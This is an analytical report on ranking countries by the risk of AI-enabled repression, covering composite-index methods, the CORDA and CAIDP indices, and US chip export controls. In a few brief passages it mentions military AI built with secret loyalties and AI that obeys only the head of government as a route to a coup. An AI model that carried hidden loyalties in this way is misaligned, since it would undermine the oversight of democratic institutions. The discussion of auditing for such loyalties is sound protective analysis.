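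A supplier's refusal is still a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend having several suppliers as a protection against secret loyalties, but this also makes it easier for a government to replace one that objects. Companies may also have no constitutional right to set such limits. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomes Lin's ruling but notes that she left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

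There is also a democratic objection to relying on companies. Nobody elected Amodei, and a supplier that can block surveillance could also block something voters wanted. Limits written by a legislature would be more legitimate, and it would be harder for a government to avoid them by changing supplier.

### What would move a democracy up or down?

A ranking by capacity should put the United States beside China and most other democracies well below both. A ranking by present misuse has a different order. The recorded detentions of protesters put Russia above Britain and the Netherlands, and the Xinjiang camps put China higher still. Israel's rank depends heavily on whether the analyst counts people in Gaza. If the analyst does, Lavender is a strong reason to rank Israel high.

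A democracy's position can change fastest on vulnerability. Democracy scores reflect some of that change, but an analyst should also look for developments specific to AI. In the table, "up" means towards greater danger.

| Development | Measure affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The government links police, tax and welfare records | Capacity | Up |
| Police use AI matches to detain peaceful protesters | Present misuse | Up |
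| The army replaces soldiers with AI that obeys only the head of government | Vulnerability | Up |
| The legislature requires a warrant for bought personal data | Vulnerability | Down |
| Officials publish test results and drop systems that fail | Vulnerability | Down |
| Independent auditors check military AI for secret loyalties | Vulnerability | Down |

The ranking should give a law less weight than a record of officials obeying it, as the vague search logs of Flock's users show. Halvia could therefore pass an excellent privacy law and still move up the risk ranking if its prime minister controlled the regulator responsible for enforcing it.

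The Anthropic case will also test the United States. If the government loses before the full court and complies, the country should move down a little on vulnerability. If the government lost and ignored the ruling, the country should move up sharply, because most of its other safeguards also depend on the executive obeying the courts. A government win would be harder to interpret, because judges would have reviewed the government's decision but also left future administrations freer to punish suppliers that refuse their demands.

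## How are the indicators combined, and how stable is the order?

A composite index turns separate scores for a country's AI capability, surveillance and repression into a single number by rescaling, weighting and combining them. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides this work into ten steps, from defining what the index should measure to presenting the results. Several of these steps involve choices that have no single right answer and can change the order of the countries.

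### Choosing indicators and putting them on one scale

The handbook warns against mixing inputs with outputs, such as adding research spending to the number of new products in an innovation index. Surveillance equipment is an input to repression, while political arrests are an output. An index of present misuse should therefore rely mostly on arrests and similar harms, and an index of capacity mostly on equipment. An overall score that includes both is harder to interpret.

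The indicators also come in different units, such as chips, cameras and prisoners. The usual remedy is min-max rescaling:

rescaled score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is a country's raw value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among all the countries. The lowest country scores 0 and the highest 100. A country's score therefore depends on which others are on the list. If the country with the most chips dropped out, all the others except the lowest would score higher on capability, even if they had the same number of chips as before.

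Extreme values cause a bigger problem. Suppose the countries on a list have between 1,000 and 1 million AI chips. A country with 10,000 chips scores only 0.9 out of 100, although it has many times the roughly 580 chips that the earlier estimate found were needed to read the messages of 50 million people. If the analyst first takes logarithms, so that every tenfold increase counts the same, the country scores 33. The United Nations did this with telephones and electricity in its Technology Achievement Index, because both matter most at the early stages of technological progress. The same is true of chips for domestic surveillance. Logarithms are less suitable for measuring rivalry between great powers, where each needs more compute than the other.

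### Two averages, two orders

The analyst then has to average the rescaled scores. For three indicators, the two common formulas are:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

The weights, w, add up to 1. If they are equal, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. The table applies both formulas, with equal weights, to three invented countries. Higher scores mean more danger.

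| Country | Capability | Surveillance | Repression | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 25 | 60.0 | 52.2 |
| B | 10 | 85 | 95 | 63.3 | 43.2 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 60 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

B ranks as the most dangerous country by the arithmetic mean, and C as the least. The geometric mean of the same data reverses the order.

With the arithmetic mean, each extra point of repression makes up for a missing point of capability, so B's harsh police offset its lack of AI. This is reasonable for a general measure of how badly a state may treat people. With the geometric mean, a very low score on one indicator lowers the combined score more, which suits the view that AI-enabled repression requires both the technology and a government inclined to abuse it. This is also why multiplying the scores came closer to Amodei's order than adding them did.

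The geometric mean also has faults. B has few chips, but domestic surveillance doesn't need many, so its score of 43.2 probably understates the danger to B's own people. The geometric mean also gives a low score to a powerful state whose rulers have not yet begun to repress their critics. And a single zero makes the whole score zero, which is a problem because min-max rescaling gives the lowest country on each indicator a zero. The analyst can start the scale at 1 or 10 instead, but that choice also affects the ranks.

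The order can also depend on whether the scale measures risk or safety. An analyst could turn each risk score into a safety score by subtracting it from 100. This would not change the order under the arithmetic mean, but it would under the geometric mean. The geometric means of the safety scores are 24.7 for A, 18.9 for B and 41.6 for C, so B is now the most dangerous and C the safest. Low scores pull down a geometric mean more than an arithmetic mean, so a single low score can make a country look safe on a risk scale but dangerous on a safety scale.

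The analyst can also compare countries two at a time, without averaging, and count the indicators on which each is worse. B is worse than both A and C on surveillance and repression, so B comes first. A and C tie because they are equal on surveillance and each is worse than the other on one indicator. Rescaling cannot affect this result, but the size of the gaps between countries has no effect either. The order would be the same if B's capability were 94 instead of 10.

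The next table adds a version with capability on a logarithmic scale, assuming that the original scores came from chip counts between 1,000 and 1 million. A's capability is then 99.3, B's 66.8 and C's 91.4.

| Method, with equal weights | Order, most dangerous first |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | B, A, C |
| Geometric mean | C, A, B |
| Either mean, capability on a logarithmic scale | B, C, A |
| Geometric mean of safety scores | B, A, C |
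| Comparison in pairs | B, then A and C tied |

B comes first in every row but one, which is some reason to think it belongs near the top. There is much less support for saying whether A is more dangerous than C.

Real indices can be this sensitive. The OECD's handbook recalculates the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries, combining equally weighted indicators in three ways. South Korea was fifth by the arithmetic mean and 16th by the geometric mean, probably because it scored very low on internet use and on royalties from abroad. But Finland, the United States, Sweden and Japan took the first four places, in varying order, under all three methods. Countries that do well or badly on nearly every indicator tend to stay near the same rank whichever method is used, so the top and bottom of a list are usually more reliable than the middle.

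### Missing data, weights and double counting

Secretive governments leave gaps in the data. Some gaps arise by chance, while others depend on the missing value itself, as when rich households refuse to report their income. The second kind is likely with repression, since the worst offenders have the most to hide, but no statistical test can confirm that a gap is of this kind. Suppose B conceals its surveillance system. If an analyst averages only the two remaining scores, B gets 52.5 and falls from first place to last. Filling the gap with 60, the surveillance score of both other countries, gives B 55, which is still last. A careful analyst would also calculate B's score with a high value for surveillance and publish both results.

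Weights are harder to defend because, as the OECD acknowledges, they are essentially value judgements. Equal weights are too, and they can hide a lack of evidence for choosing any others. In an arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another. B leads when capability has a third of the weight, but A leads if that rises to 36 percent and the other two indicators share the rest equally.

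An analyst can test how much the result depends on the weights by trying every possible set and recording which country comes first. Each of the three invented countries comes first in the following share of sets.

| Country in first place | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% of possible weights | 37% |
| B | 58% | 34% |
| C | Under 1% | 29% |

Many of these sets are unreasonable, such as those that give repression almost no weight. An analyst could get a clearer answer by excluding them, but would have to give reasons. One method is to ask experts to divide 100 points among the indicators. The handbook suggests using no more than 10 to 12 indicators for this, because people become inconsistent when there are too many.

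Double counting changes the weights unintentionally. If the analyst adds a fourth indicator, political prisoners, whose values match those of repression, then repression effectively has half of the total weight instead of a third. The arithmetic means become 51.3 for A, 71.3 for B and 58.8 for C, so C overtakes A and B's lead grows from about three points to more than 12.

Two indicators that rise and fall together may still measure different things, so a high correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. In the handbook's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they might describe separate stages of adopting technology. Linked databases and political arrests may also rise together because, as Xu found in China, the databases lead to arrests. An analyst might keep both in an index of overall danger, but would find it harder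 to justify including censorship, press freedom and a democracy score that already covers both.

### The CORDA index

CORDA, a student-run group that works on AI and democracy, has built a pilot index of how vulnerable countries are to democratic backsliding amplified by AI. It covers 27 countries and has five parts, which CORDA calls drivers:

- economic inequality, as AI replaces workers and governments rely less on taxing them
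- a polluted information environment, with fake content and targeted propaganda
- splits within the elite, as AI concentrates wealth
- weak state capacity, as AI develops faster than governments can regulate it
- polarisation, as recommendation algorithms amplify outrage

CORDA used 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 general ones about the health of democracy. It applied min-max rescaling and took the arithmetic mean of the drivers. A high score means resilience, so anyone combining it with a risk score has to reverse it first. Denmark has the highest score, 86.2, and China the lowest, 28.6.

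The index contains little about surveillance capacity, so a democracy could probably install facial recognition on every street without losing many points. CORDA names surveillance and the screening of officials for loyalty as threats to model in future. The index also omits the replacement of officials by AI that obeys the head of government, one of the routes to a coup described earlier.

The ten most resilient countries are all liberal democracies, and CORDA suggests that strong institutions give them some protection. This may be true, but the result is partly built into the index. CORDA included the general indicators so that authoritarian states would lose more points than democracies for the same level of AI. It based this decision on a conversation with Jeba Sania, lead author of the study of six AI systems discussed earlier. The published study offers little support for the decision,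 since it found no clear division between regimes in the features that enable abuse. The countries at either end of the index are also much like those in an ordinary democracy ranking. *Democracy, Backsliding and the Need for a Weekly Radar*, a blog post on V-Dem's results, lists Denmark among the three highest scorers for liberal democracy in 2025 and China among the lowest. It would be useful to know how much the order changes without the 29 AI indicators. If it hardly changes, the index is mostly another measure of democracy.

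CORDA tested other ways of filling gaps, rescaling and weighting, and the order was almost always stable. The exception was the geometric mean, under which New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th because of its relatively weak polarisation score. That would put a liberal democracy in the bottom third, alongside mainly authoritarian and hybrid regimes.

A country can fall nine places without a large change in its score. If it had 90 on four drivers and 40 on the fifth, its arithmetic mean would be 80 and its geometric mean 76.5. Adjacent countries on CORDA's list are on average only 2.2 points apart, and where the gaps are smaller, a small drop in score can move a country down many places.

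New Zealand's fall is a reason to examine the polarisation driver before choosing a formula. CORDA found that the polarisation indicators fit together much less well than those of the other drivers, and that polarisation was the weakest driver for every country in the top two thirds of the list. A geometric mean gives such a low score more influence, so errors in it affect the result more. But the finding about fit is uncertain, because the OECD's handbook advises against this type of statistical analysis when there are few countries compared with indicators, and CORDA has 27 countries and 117 indicators.

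### The AI and Democratic Values Index

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, publishes a larger index that measures something else. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), by CAIDP's founder, presents the results of the sixth and latest edition, which rates 90 countries on 12 metrics and sorts them into five tiers.

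| | CORDA pilot | AI and Democratic Values Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Vulnerability to AI-amplified backsliding | AI policies and commitments |
| Countries | 27 | 90 |
| Inputs | 117 indicators in five drivers | 12 metrics |
| Result | Scores and ranks | Five tiers |
| Best rated | Denmark | Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Britain |
| China | Last | Tier IV |

Four of the 12 metrics record whether a government has endorsed a document: the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and guidance on AI and privacy. Others cover implementation, public participation in AI policy, algorithmic transparency, and whether the country has an independent AI agency. CAIDP can check most of these in public documents, so its ratings are easier to verify than expert judgements of repression. The metrics do not measure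 chips, cameras or arrests.

A country can therefore be in the top tier with good policies and worrying practices. Britain is there despite its loosely regulated face-recognition vans. Rotenberg lists Canada's proposed AI and data act among the country's strengths, though he also says it failed to pass Parliament in 2024. The index is useful for finding out which governments have accepted rules that citizens could later invoke, but states in the top tier may still misuse AI.

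The United States fell to Tier III in 2026. Rotenberg attributes this to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments and its repeal of earlier federal rules. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have helped the country's standing. If so, the rating combines two levels of government moving in opposite directions, and readers can infer little from it about what federal agencies may do.

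Comparisons between editions also need care. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) explains that the first edition covered 30 countries and that later ones added countries and revised the metrics. Some countries may have changed tier because the metrics changed.

### False precision and the use of bands

A score of 86.2 is only as precise as the data behind it. Suppose each of the nine scores for A, B and C has a random error with a standard deviation of five points, which is modest for expert judgements. Even if the arithmetic mean is the right formula, these errors would put A ahead of B about one time in five, and C ahead of A about one time in three.

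Ranks can exaggerate small differences further. The United States fell from 28th to 34th in the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index in 2025 after its score dropped by 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 10 (EIU, 2026).

One remedy is to publish the uncertainty, as V-Dem does. The *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes scores that also come with uncertainty estimates. According to its *Global State of Democracy Indices Technical Procedures Guide*, International IDEA draws on 154 indicators for 174 countries but does not combine them into a single index of democracy. Separate scores for present misuse, capacity and vulnerability would likewise let a reader see that Tarsk, the poor dictatorship, jails protesters and that Meridon, the rich one-party state, has the datacenters, without having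 to weigh one against the other.

Another remedy is to group countries into bands. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), which compares how countries govern AI, sorts 40 of them into three tiers. Bands avoid claiming that a country is 14th rather than 15th, but they make tiny differences in score look important at the boundaries. If one band ended at 60 on the arithmetic scale, A would be exactly on the boundary, and an error of a fraction of a point would decide its band.

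A better approach is to calculate the index in every defensible way and report the range of ranks each country receives. Across the five methods in the earlier table, A ranks second or third, while B and C each rank anywhere from first to third. An analyst could then assign a country to a band only if it stays there under nearly all the methods, and mark the rest as uncertain. This would leave many countries in the middle without a clear category, because the data do not support one.

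### Checking an index against later events

Testing different formulas shows whether a ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. A vulnerability index is implicitly a forecast, so an analyst can check whether the countries rated as vulnerable later get worse.

The analyst has to fix the test in advance by publishing the scores, naming the events that would count and setting a date. One such event might be a fall of more than 0.1 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index within five years. Another might be a court record or leaked file showing that police used AI to detain peaceful critics. The analyst then compares the risk index with a simpler forecast, such as one based only on last year's democracy score. If the simpler forecast is just as accurate, the AI indicators have not improved the prediction.

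The event must also be separate from the index. The OECD's handbook makes this point about indices of sustainable development, many of which include national income, which has to be removed before testing how the index relates to income. CORDA's index contains many indicators of democratic health, so a close match with V-Dem's scores would partly reflect the overlap between the two.

The result can depend on which index is used. Pew Research Center compares three ratings of American democracy. In 2025, the EIU's and Freedom House's ratings fell only slightly, while V-Dem's fell more. The indices also differ on the global trend. The EIU found that democracy stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline, but V-Dem still found far more countries moving towards autocracy than towards democracy. A forecast of continued decline could therefore be correct according to V-Dem but wrong according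 to the EIU.

Large changes are also rare. In the statement accompanying its latest dataset, V-Dem notes that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. If only two of CORDA's 27 countries suffered a serious decline, the chance that both would be among the nine it rated most vulnerable by luck alone is about one in ten, so that result would be weak evidence that the ranking works. With three declines, the chance that all would be among those nine is about one in 35. A convincing test needs more countries, more years or smaller, more frequent events, such as the dismissal of a data-protection regulator.

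An analyst could test the index without waiting by calculating what it would have shown in 2015 and comparing that with what happened afterwards. This requires the data as they stood in 2015, because V-Dem's revised scores for past years may reflect hindsight. The comparison would test only the general indicators, since few of the AI indicators could have existed then.

Forecasts of AI misuse are harder to check than forecasts of democratic decline. If a closed state has a high risk score and no abuse comes to light, the forecast may have been wrong, or the state may have hidden what it did. Few countries have had leaks like those from Xinjiang. An analyst should record such cases as unresolved and revisit them when a government falls or its files become public.

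## What goes wrong when a ranking becomes policy?

An official deciding on an export licence application has to grant or refuse it, even if an analyst would mark the country as unresolved. Export controls are rules that require a licence to send a product or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The United States has used them since 2022 to limit who can get advanced AI chips, and has repeatedly sorted countries into groups for this purpose. None of these groups came from a ranking of AI-enabled authoritarian risk, but their history is the best available guide to what would happen if a government adopted such a ranking.

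### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a few days before it left office. A trade law summary, *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to destinations that accept certain safety and security measures. The rule placed every country in one of three tiers.

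| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | About 150 others, including Estonia, India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | A default limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran and Russia, and also Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

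The official unit was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 790 million per country came to roughly 50,000 H100s.

Estonia was in the same tier as Saudi Arabia, although Estonia had the freest internet of the 38 countries in *Freedom on the Net 2026* and V-Dem places Saudi Arabia in its lowest group. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), describes the tiers as based partly on each country's security relationship with the United States. Those relationships don't fully explain the tiers, since Estonia and Poland belong to NATO and were in the second tier, while neutral Ireland was in the first.

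In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. Industry and American partners had protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. One of the administration's complaints was that the rule had relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status. A public list of this kind can offend friendly governments even if its limits never affect them.

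### Chips for the Gulf

President Trump's administration abandoned the tiers while he was in Riyadh, at the start of a tour on which he announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The Saudi state owns Humain, and G42 is an Emirati company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser.

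If a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, each company could buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents. The Diffusion Rule's default limit was 50,000 for a whole country over three years, although approved companies could have exceeded it.

The announced conditions covered security and reporting, which help keep the chips from reaching China but do little to protect Emirati dissidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf states but not rely on them too heavily. They cite these governments' close ties to Beijing and "a desire to use AI for surveillance and social control".

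Their own model helps explain why the chips go there anyway. It ranks the Emirates first among ten countries for the value of a new datacenter, mainly because large projects there start running after about 22 months. Projects move this quickly partly because Gulf governments can override political opposition. So the lack of constraint that ought to raise a country's risk score also makes it attractive to investors.

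### The November 2026 rule

The newest American controls took effect on 19 November 2026. They appear in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the controls, rather than the bureau.

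The first part, on remote access, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a datacenter anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the datacenter will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Datacenters that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

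The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau's stated criterion is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files regular reports. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

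This list doesn't match how repressive countries are either. Brazil is a democracy, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that the rule gives no reason for including Brazil. According to the newsletter, the reason is probably a project at the port of Pecém, the site of a planned TikTok datacenter. Turkey, whose police routinely arrest people for criticising the president online, is on neither the new list nor the older ones.

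The list makes more sense as a judgement about China. Singapore is on it because chips sent there might end up under Chinese control, whatever Singapore's own government would do with them. The bureau justifies the remote-access rule on the grounds that AI could support foreign military and intelligence work, such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Those are dangers to other countries, and the examples do not include governments repressing their own citizens.

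One exemption shows how far these priorities can be from a concern with authoritarianism. Chinese companies may keep using foreign datacenters for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. The bureau considers these systems a lesser security threat. Yet Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first partly because of the suspected use of TikTok's recommendation algorithm for propaganda.

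### How the listed governments responded

The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing processors may have reached China. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which the company denies. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a hub for such trade and would examine datacenters more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule, and its officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found empty server racks.

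Revenue can be a badly misleading indicator of where chips are used. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Nvidia recorded 22 percent of its global chip revenue in Singapore in 2025, but customers used only 1 percent of the chips there, because most go directly from the factory to other countries. The low figure doesn't rule out diversion, though. American inspectors visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, and the United States still considered the country a diversion risk 17 months later. The article also reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips.

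Malaysia has both cooperated with Washington and resisted it. The News International reports that Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved datacenter projects not to do business with Megaspeed or six related companies that Washington had blacklisted. But in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts that American companies may have to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but refuses to let Washington keep Chinese companies from investing there. The licence requirement concerns advanced chips sent to Malaysia, not chips made there, so the two governments seem to be negotiating over more than the published rule.

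A week earlier, in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026), Anwar said that Malaysia was not leaning towards either power but that he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He has since sought a common position among Southeast Asian governments, which have a reason to bargain jointly because they are on the same list.

### Controls based on human rights

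Some export controls do aim at repression. In October 2019, the US Commerce Department cited abuses in Xinjiang when it added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence for American goods. Twenty were police bodies in the region and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

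In 2021 the department added NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, spyware that governments had used against journalists and activists. NSO is based in Israel, an American partner, so a list of hostile countries would have missed it.

The European Union revised its export rules in 2021. Member states can now require a licence for cyber-surveillance products that are not on the ordinary control list if the products may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters who learn of such a use through their own checks must report it. The rules define cyber-surveillance products as those specially designed for covert surveillance, which clearly includes spyware. Street cameras fit this definition less well, although later EU guidance accepts that facial recognition can sometimes qualify.

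Little is known about the effects of these controls. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, though it might have grown faster without the blacklist. NSO was in serious financial trouble soon after its listing, and the credit rating agency Moody's warned that it might default on its debts. The listing probably contributed, but NSO was also fighting lawsuits from technology companies. A company that depends on foreign lenders is presumably easier to hurt than one whose largest market is China.

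None of this shows that the police watched or arrested fewer people. The EU reports how many licences its members grant and refuse, but a refused buyer may buy elsewhere. Saudi Arabia bought its surveillance systems from Chinese, British and Japanese companies, so it would have had other suppliers if one had refused.

Human-rights controls can also become part of a trade bargain. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have covered many subsidiaries of the surveillance companies. Within weeks it suspended the extension for a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025) explains that China agreed in return to suspend its own controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The extension covered firms blacklisted for many different reasons, so human-rights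 controls were only part of what the United States gave up, but the people affected in Xinjiang had no part in the exchange.

### Two proposals for a coalition

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He rejected the common view that the United States should spread its technology as widely as possible. Coalition members would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and share AI's economic benefits. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes all of them eventually will.

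Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. These include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stopping governments from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He also wants anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These conditions reflect present misuse and vulnerability more closely than anything in the American country lists. But Amodei names no body to judge whether a member complied and no procedure for expelling one, and he wants each state to keep full authority over its own affairs. Halvia, the imaginary democracy whose prime minister is packing the constitutional court, might well have joined before he took office. Expelling it would stop new shipments of chips, but the chips it already had would keep running.

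Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a looser network of democracies that would build datacenters faster, invest in one another's supply chains and perhaps give members preferential access to chips. They regard the Diffusion Rule as one model but suggest negotiating a more durable version with allies instead of imposing it. Phillips-Robins is not a neutral judge of the rule, because he advised the commerce secretary on technology when the department issued it. Still, negotiating with allies would respond to the protests that helped end the rule.

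The paper's main argument is about scale. The Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. When the paper adds the electricity of major American allies and India to the American total, the coalition is well ahead of China. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy for several years, but a coalition that needs India's electricity has a strong reason to keep calling it a democracy.

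### Would refusal help China's chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that selling chips in China would keep the country dependent on American technology, an argument reported in The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Its supporters reason that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Huawei would then have more money to improve its chips, engineers would write their software for those chips, and in time Huawei could sell them abroad. The United States would lose the market and its influence, because it could no longer threaten to cut off sales it had already blocked.

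One reply is that factory capacity limits China's chipmakers more than demand does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made between 1 and 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. Extra orders will not help Huawei much in the short term if it already sells everything it can make. China has also put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. That spending began eight years before the main American controls, so China already wanted independence. But in 2024 it added a fund worth as much as $47.5 billion, as one would expect if the controls had made independence more urgent.

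The United States has recently tried selling certain advanced chips to China, under conditions set by a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it sells for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. But sales cannot keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing blocks them, and it has since held up large-scale imports, reportedly leaving many H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

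Refusing to sell chips to China probably reduces the compute it has now but increases its efforts to replace American chips later. Anyone who believes, with Amodei, that the next few years will be decisive should care more about the first effect. Huang's case is stronger if the contest lasts decades.

The effect of an American refusal to sell chips also depends on how many the buyer wants. China has few to spare for giant datacenters in Malaysia or Brazil, so in the near term a refusal would limit what those countries could build. A police ministry that wanted a few hundred chips for surveillance could probably get them from a Chinese supplier.

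A seller's influence helps a dissident only if the seller uses it on the dissident's behalf. The Gulf agreements are the best current test. The US government had great leverage over the Saudi and Emirati governments when it approved chip sales to their countries, and the conditions it announced were about security.

### A rank does not decide a sale

Even a good ranking doesn't show which countries are safe enough to supply. If 27 countries are ranked from least to most risky, an official still has to choose a cut-off, and the order alone is no reason to supply the tenth country but not the 11th. The positions near any cut-off may also depend on the formula, as they did for the imaginary countries A, B and C.

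The official needs to know what difference a particular sale would make. Suppose Meridon, the rich one-party state, already has 200,000 H100s and orders another 1,000. The sale would increase its compute by half a percent and hardly affect what it can do to its citizens. Tarsk, the poor dictatorship, has almost no chips and orders the same number. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 would be more than enough to read the messages of 50 million people. An official using a ranking by capacity would refuse Meridon and supply Tarsk, which is the opposite of what they should do if the aim is to prevent governments from repressing their own citizens.

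A ranking by present misuse would correctly put Tarsk first, but it would do little to stop a rival from getting ahead in AI weapons. So a government that uses one list both to address misuse and to keep rivals from getting ahead is likely to make bad decisions about at least one of them.

### The country that writes the list

The United States is the reference point for its own lists and does not appear on them as a risk. Under V-Dem's latest classification, a rule that supplied only liberal democracies would exclude the United States, where Nvidia is based. The country would also fail Amodei's test for coalition membership today, because its agencies can still buy bulk data about Americans. Amodei partly acknowledges this by presenting the safeguards as reforms that Congress should make, but he does not suggest that the United States should have to pass them before it leads the coalition.

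Other governments would probably do the same. A ministry is unlikely to publish a low score for its own country, or for a partner whose military bases or minerals it needs. An independent body could apply the same criteria to every country, including the one that funds it. Freedom House has shown this is possible by repeatedly lowering the American score while receiving American government funding, though its loss of funding shows how vulnerable such a body can be.

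Who writes the list matters less if its criteria are public and others can repeat the assessment. The November rule gives diversion as its criterion but includes no measurement of it for any of the five countries, so Brazil cannot dispute its place on the list or know what would get it removed.

### Too few chips to control

American limits on chip exports are much higher than domestic surveillance requires. The Diffusion Rule let a single buyer outside the third tier import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, compared with the earlier estimate of about 580 for surveillance.

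| Provision | Amount in H100s | Compared with 580 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access allowed without a licence, November 2026 | About 760 | 1.3 times |
| Yearly purchases per buyer without a licence, Diffusion Rule | About 1,700 | 2.9 times |
| Default limit for a second-tier country, Diffusion Rule | About 50,000 | 86 times |

These thresholds make sense for keeping rivals away from frontier training. Thresholds low enough to prevent surveillance would also cover universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and smugglers could still carry the few chips needed for surveillance across a border.

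The January rule for China has the same weakness. By the same estimate, reading the messages of 1.4 billion people would take about 16,000 H100s. If Nvidia sold a million units of a permitted chip in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. If those chips were as fast as an H100, as the stored H200s are, that would be about 31 times the number needed.

Chip controls also don't cover software that is already public. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open-weight models.

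### How to improve a score without changing anything

A government that loses trade because of an indicator has a reason to change the indicator. Nvidia could greatly reduce Singapore's share of its revenue by billing offices elsewhere, without changing any chip's route. Malaysia is considering a public registry of chip shipments, which could expose real diversion only if officials checked the entries against the machines.

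Governments can also manipulate measures of repression. A government can reduce the number of recorded political arrests by locking up fewer critics or by shutting out the people who count the arrests. It can also improve its rating in the AI and Democratic Values Index by endorsing documents, without removing any surveillance cameras.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, and many governments used it to attract investors. The bank abolished it in 2021 after investigators found that staff, under pressure from their superiors, had altered data to keep China in 78th place in the 2018 edition, when it would otherwise have been 85th. Governments would probably have more to gain from moving up a ranking that determined their access to AI chips.

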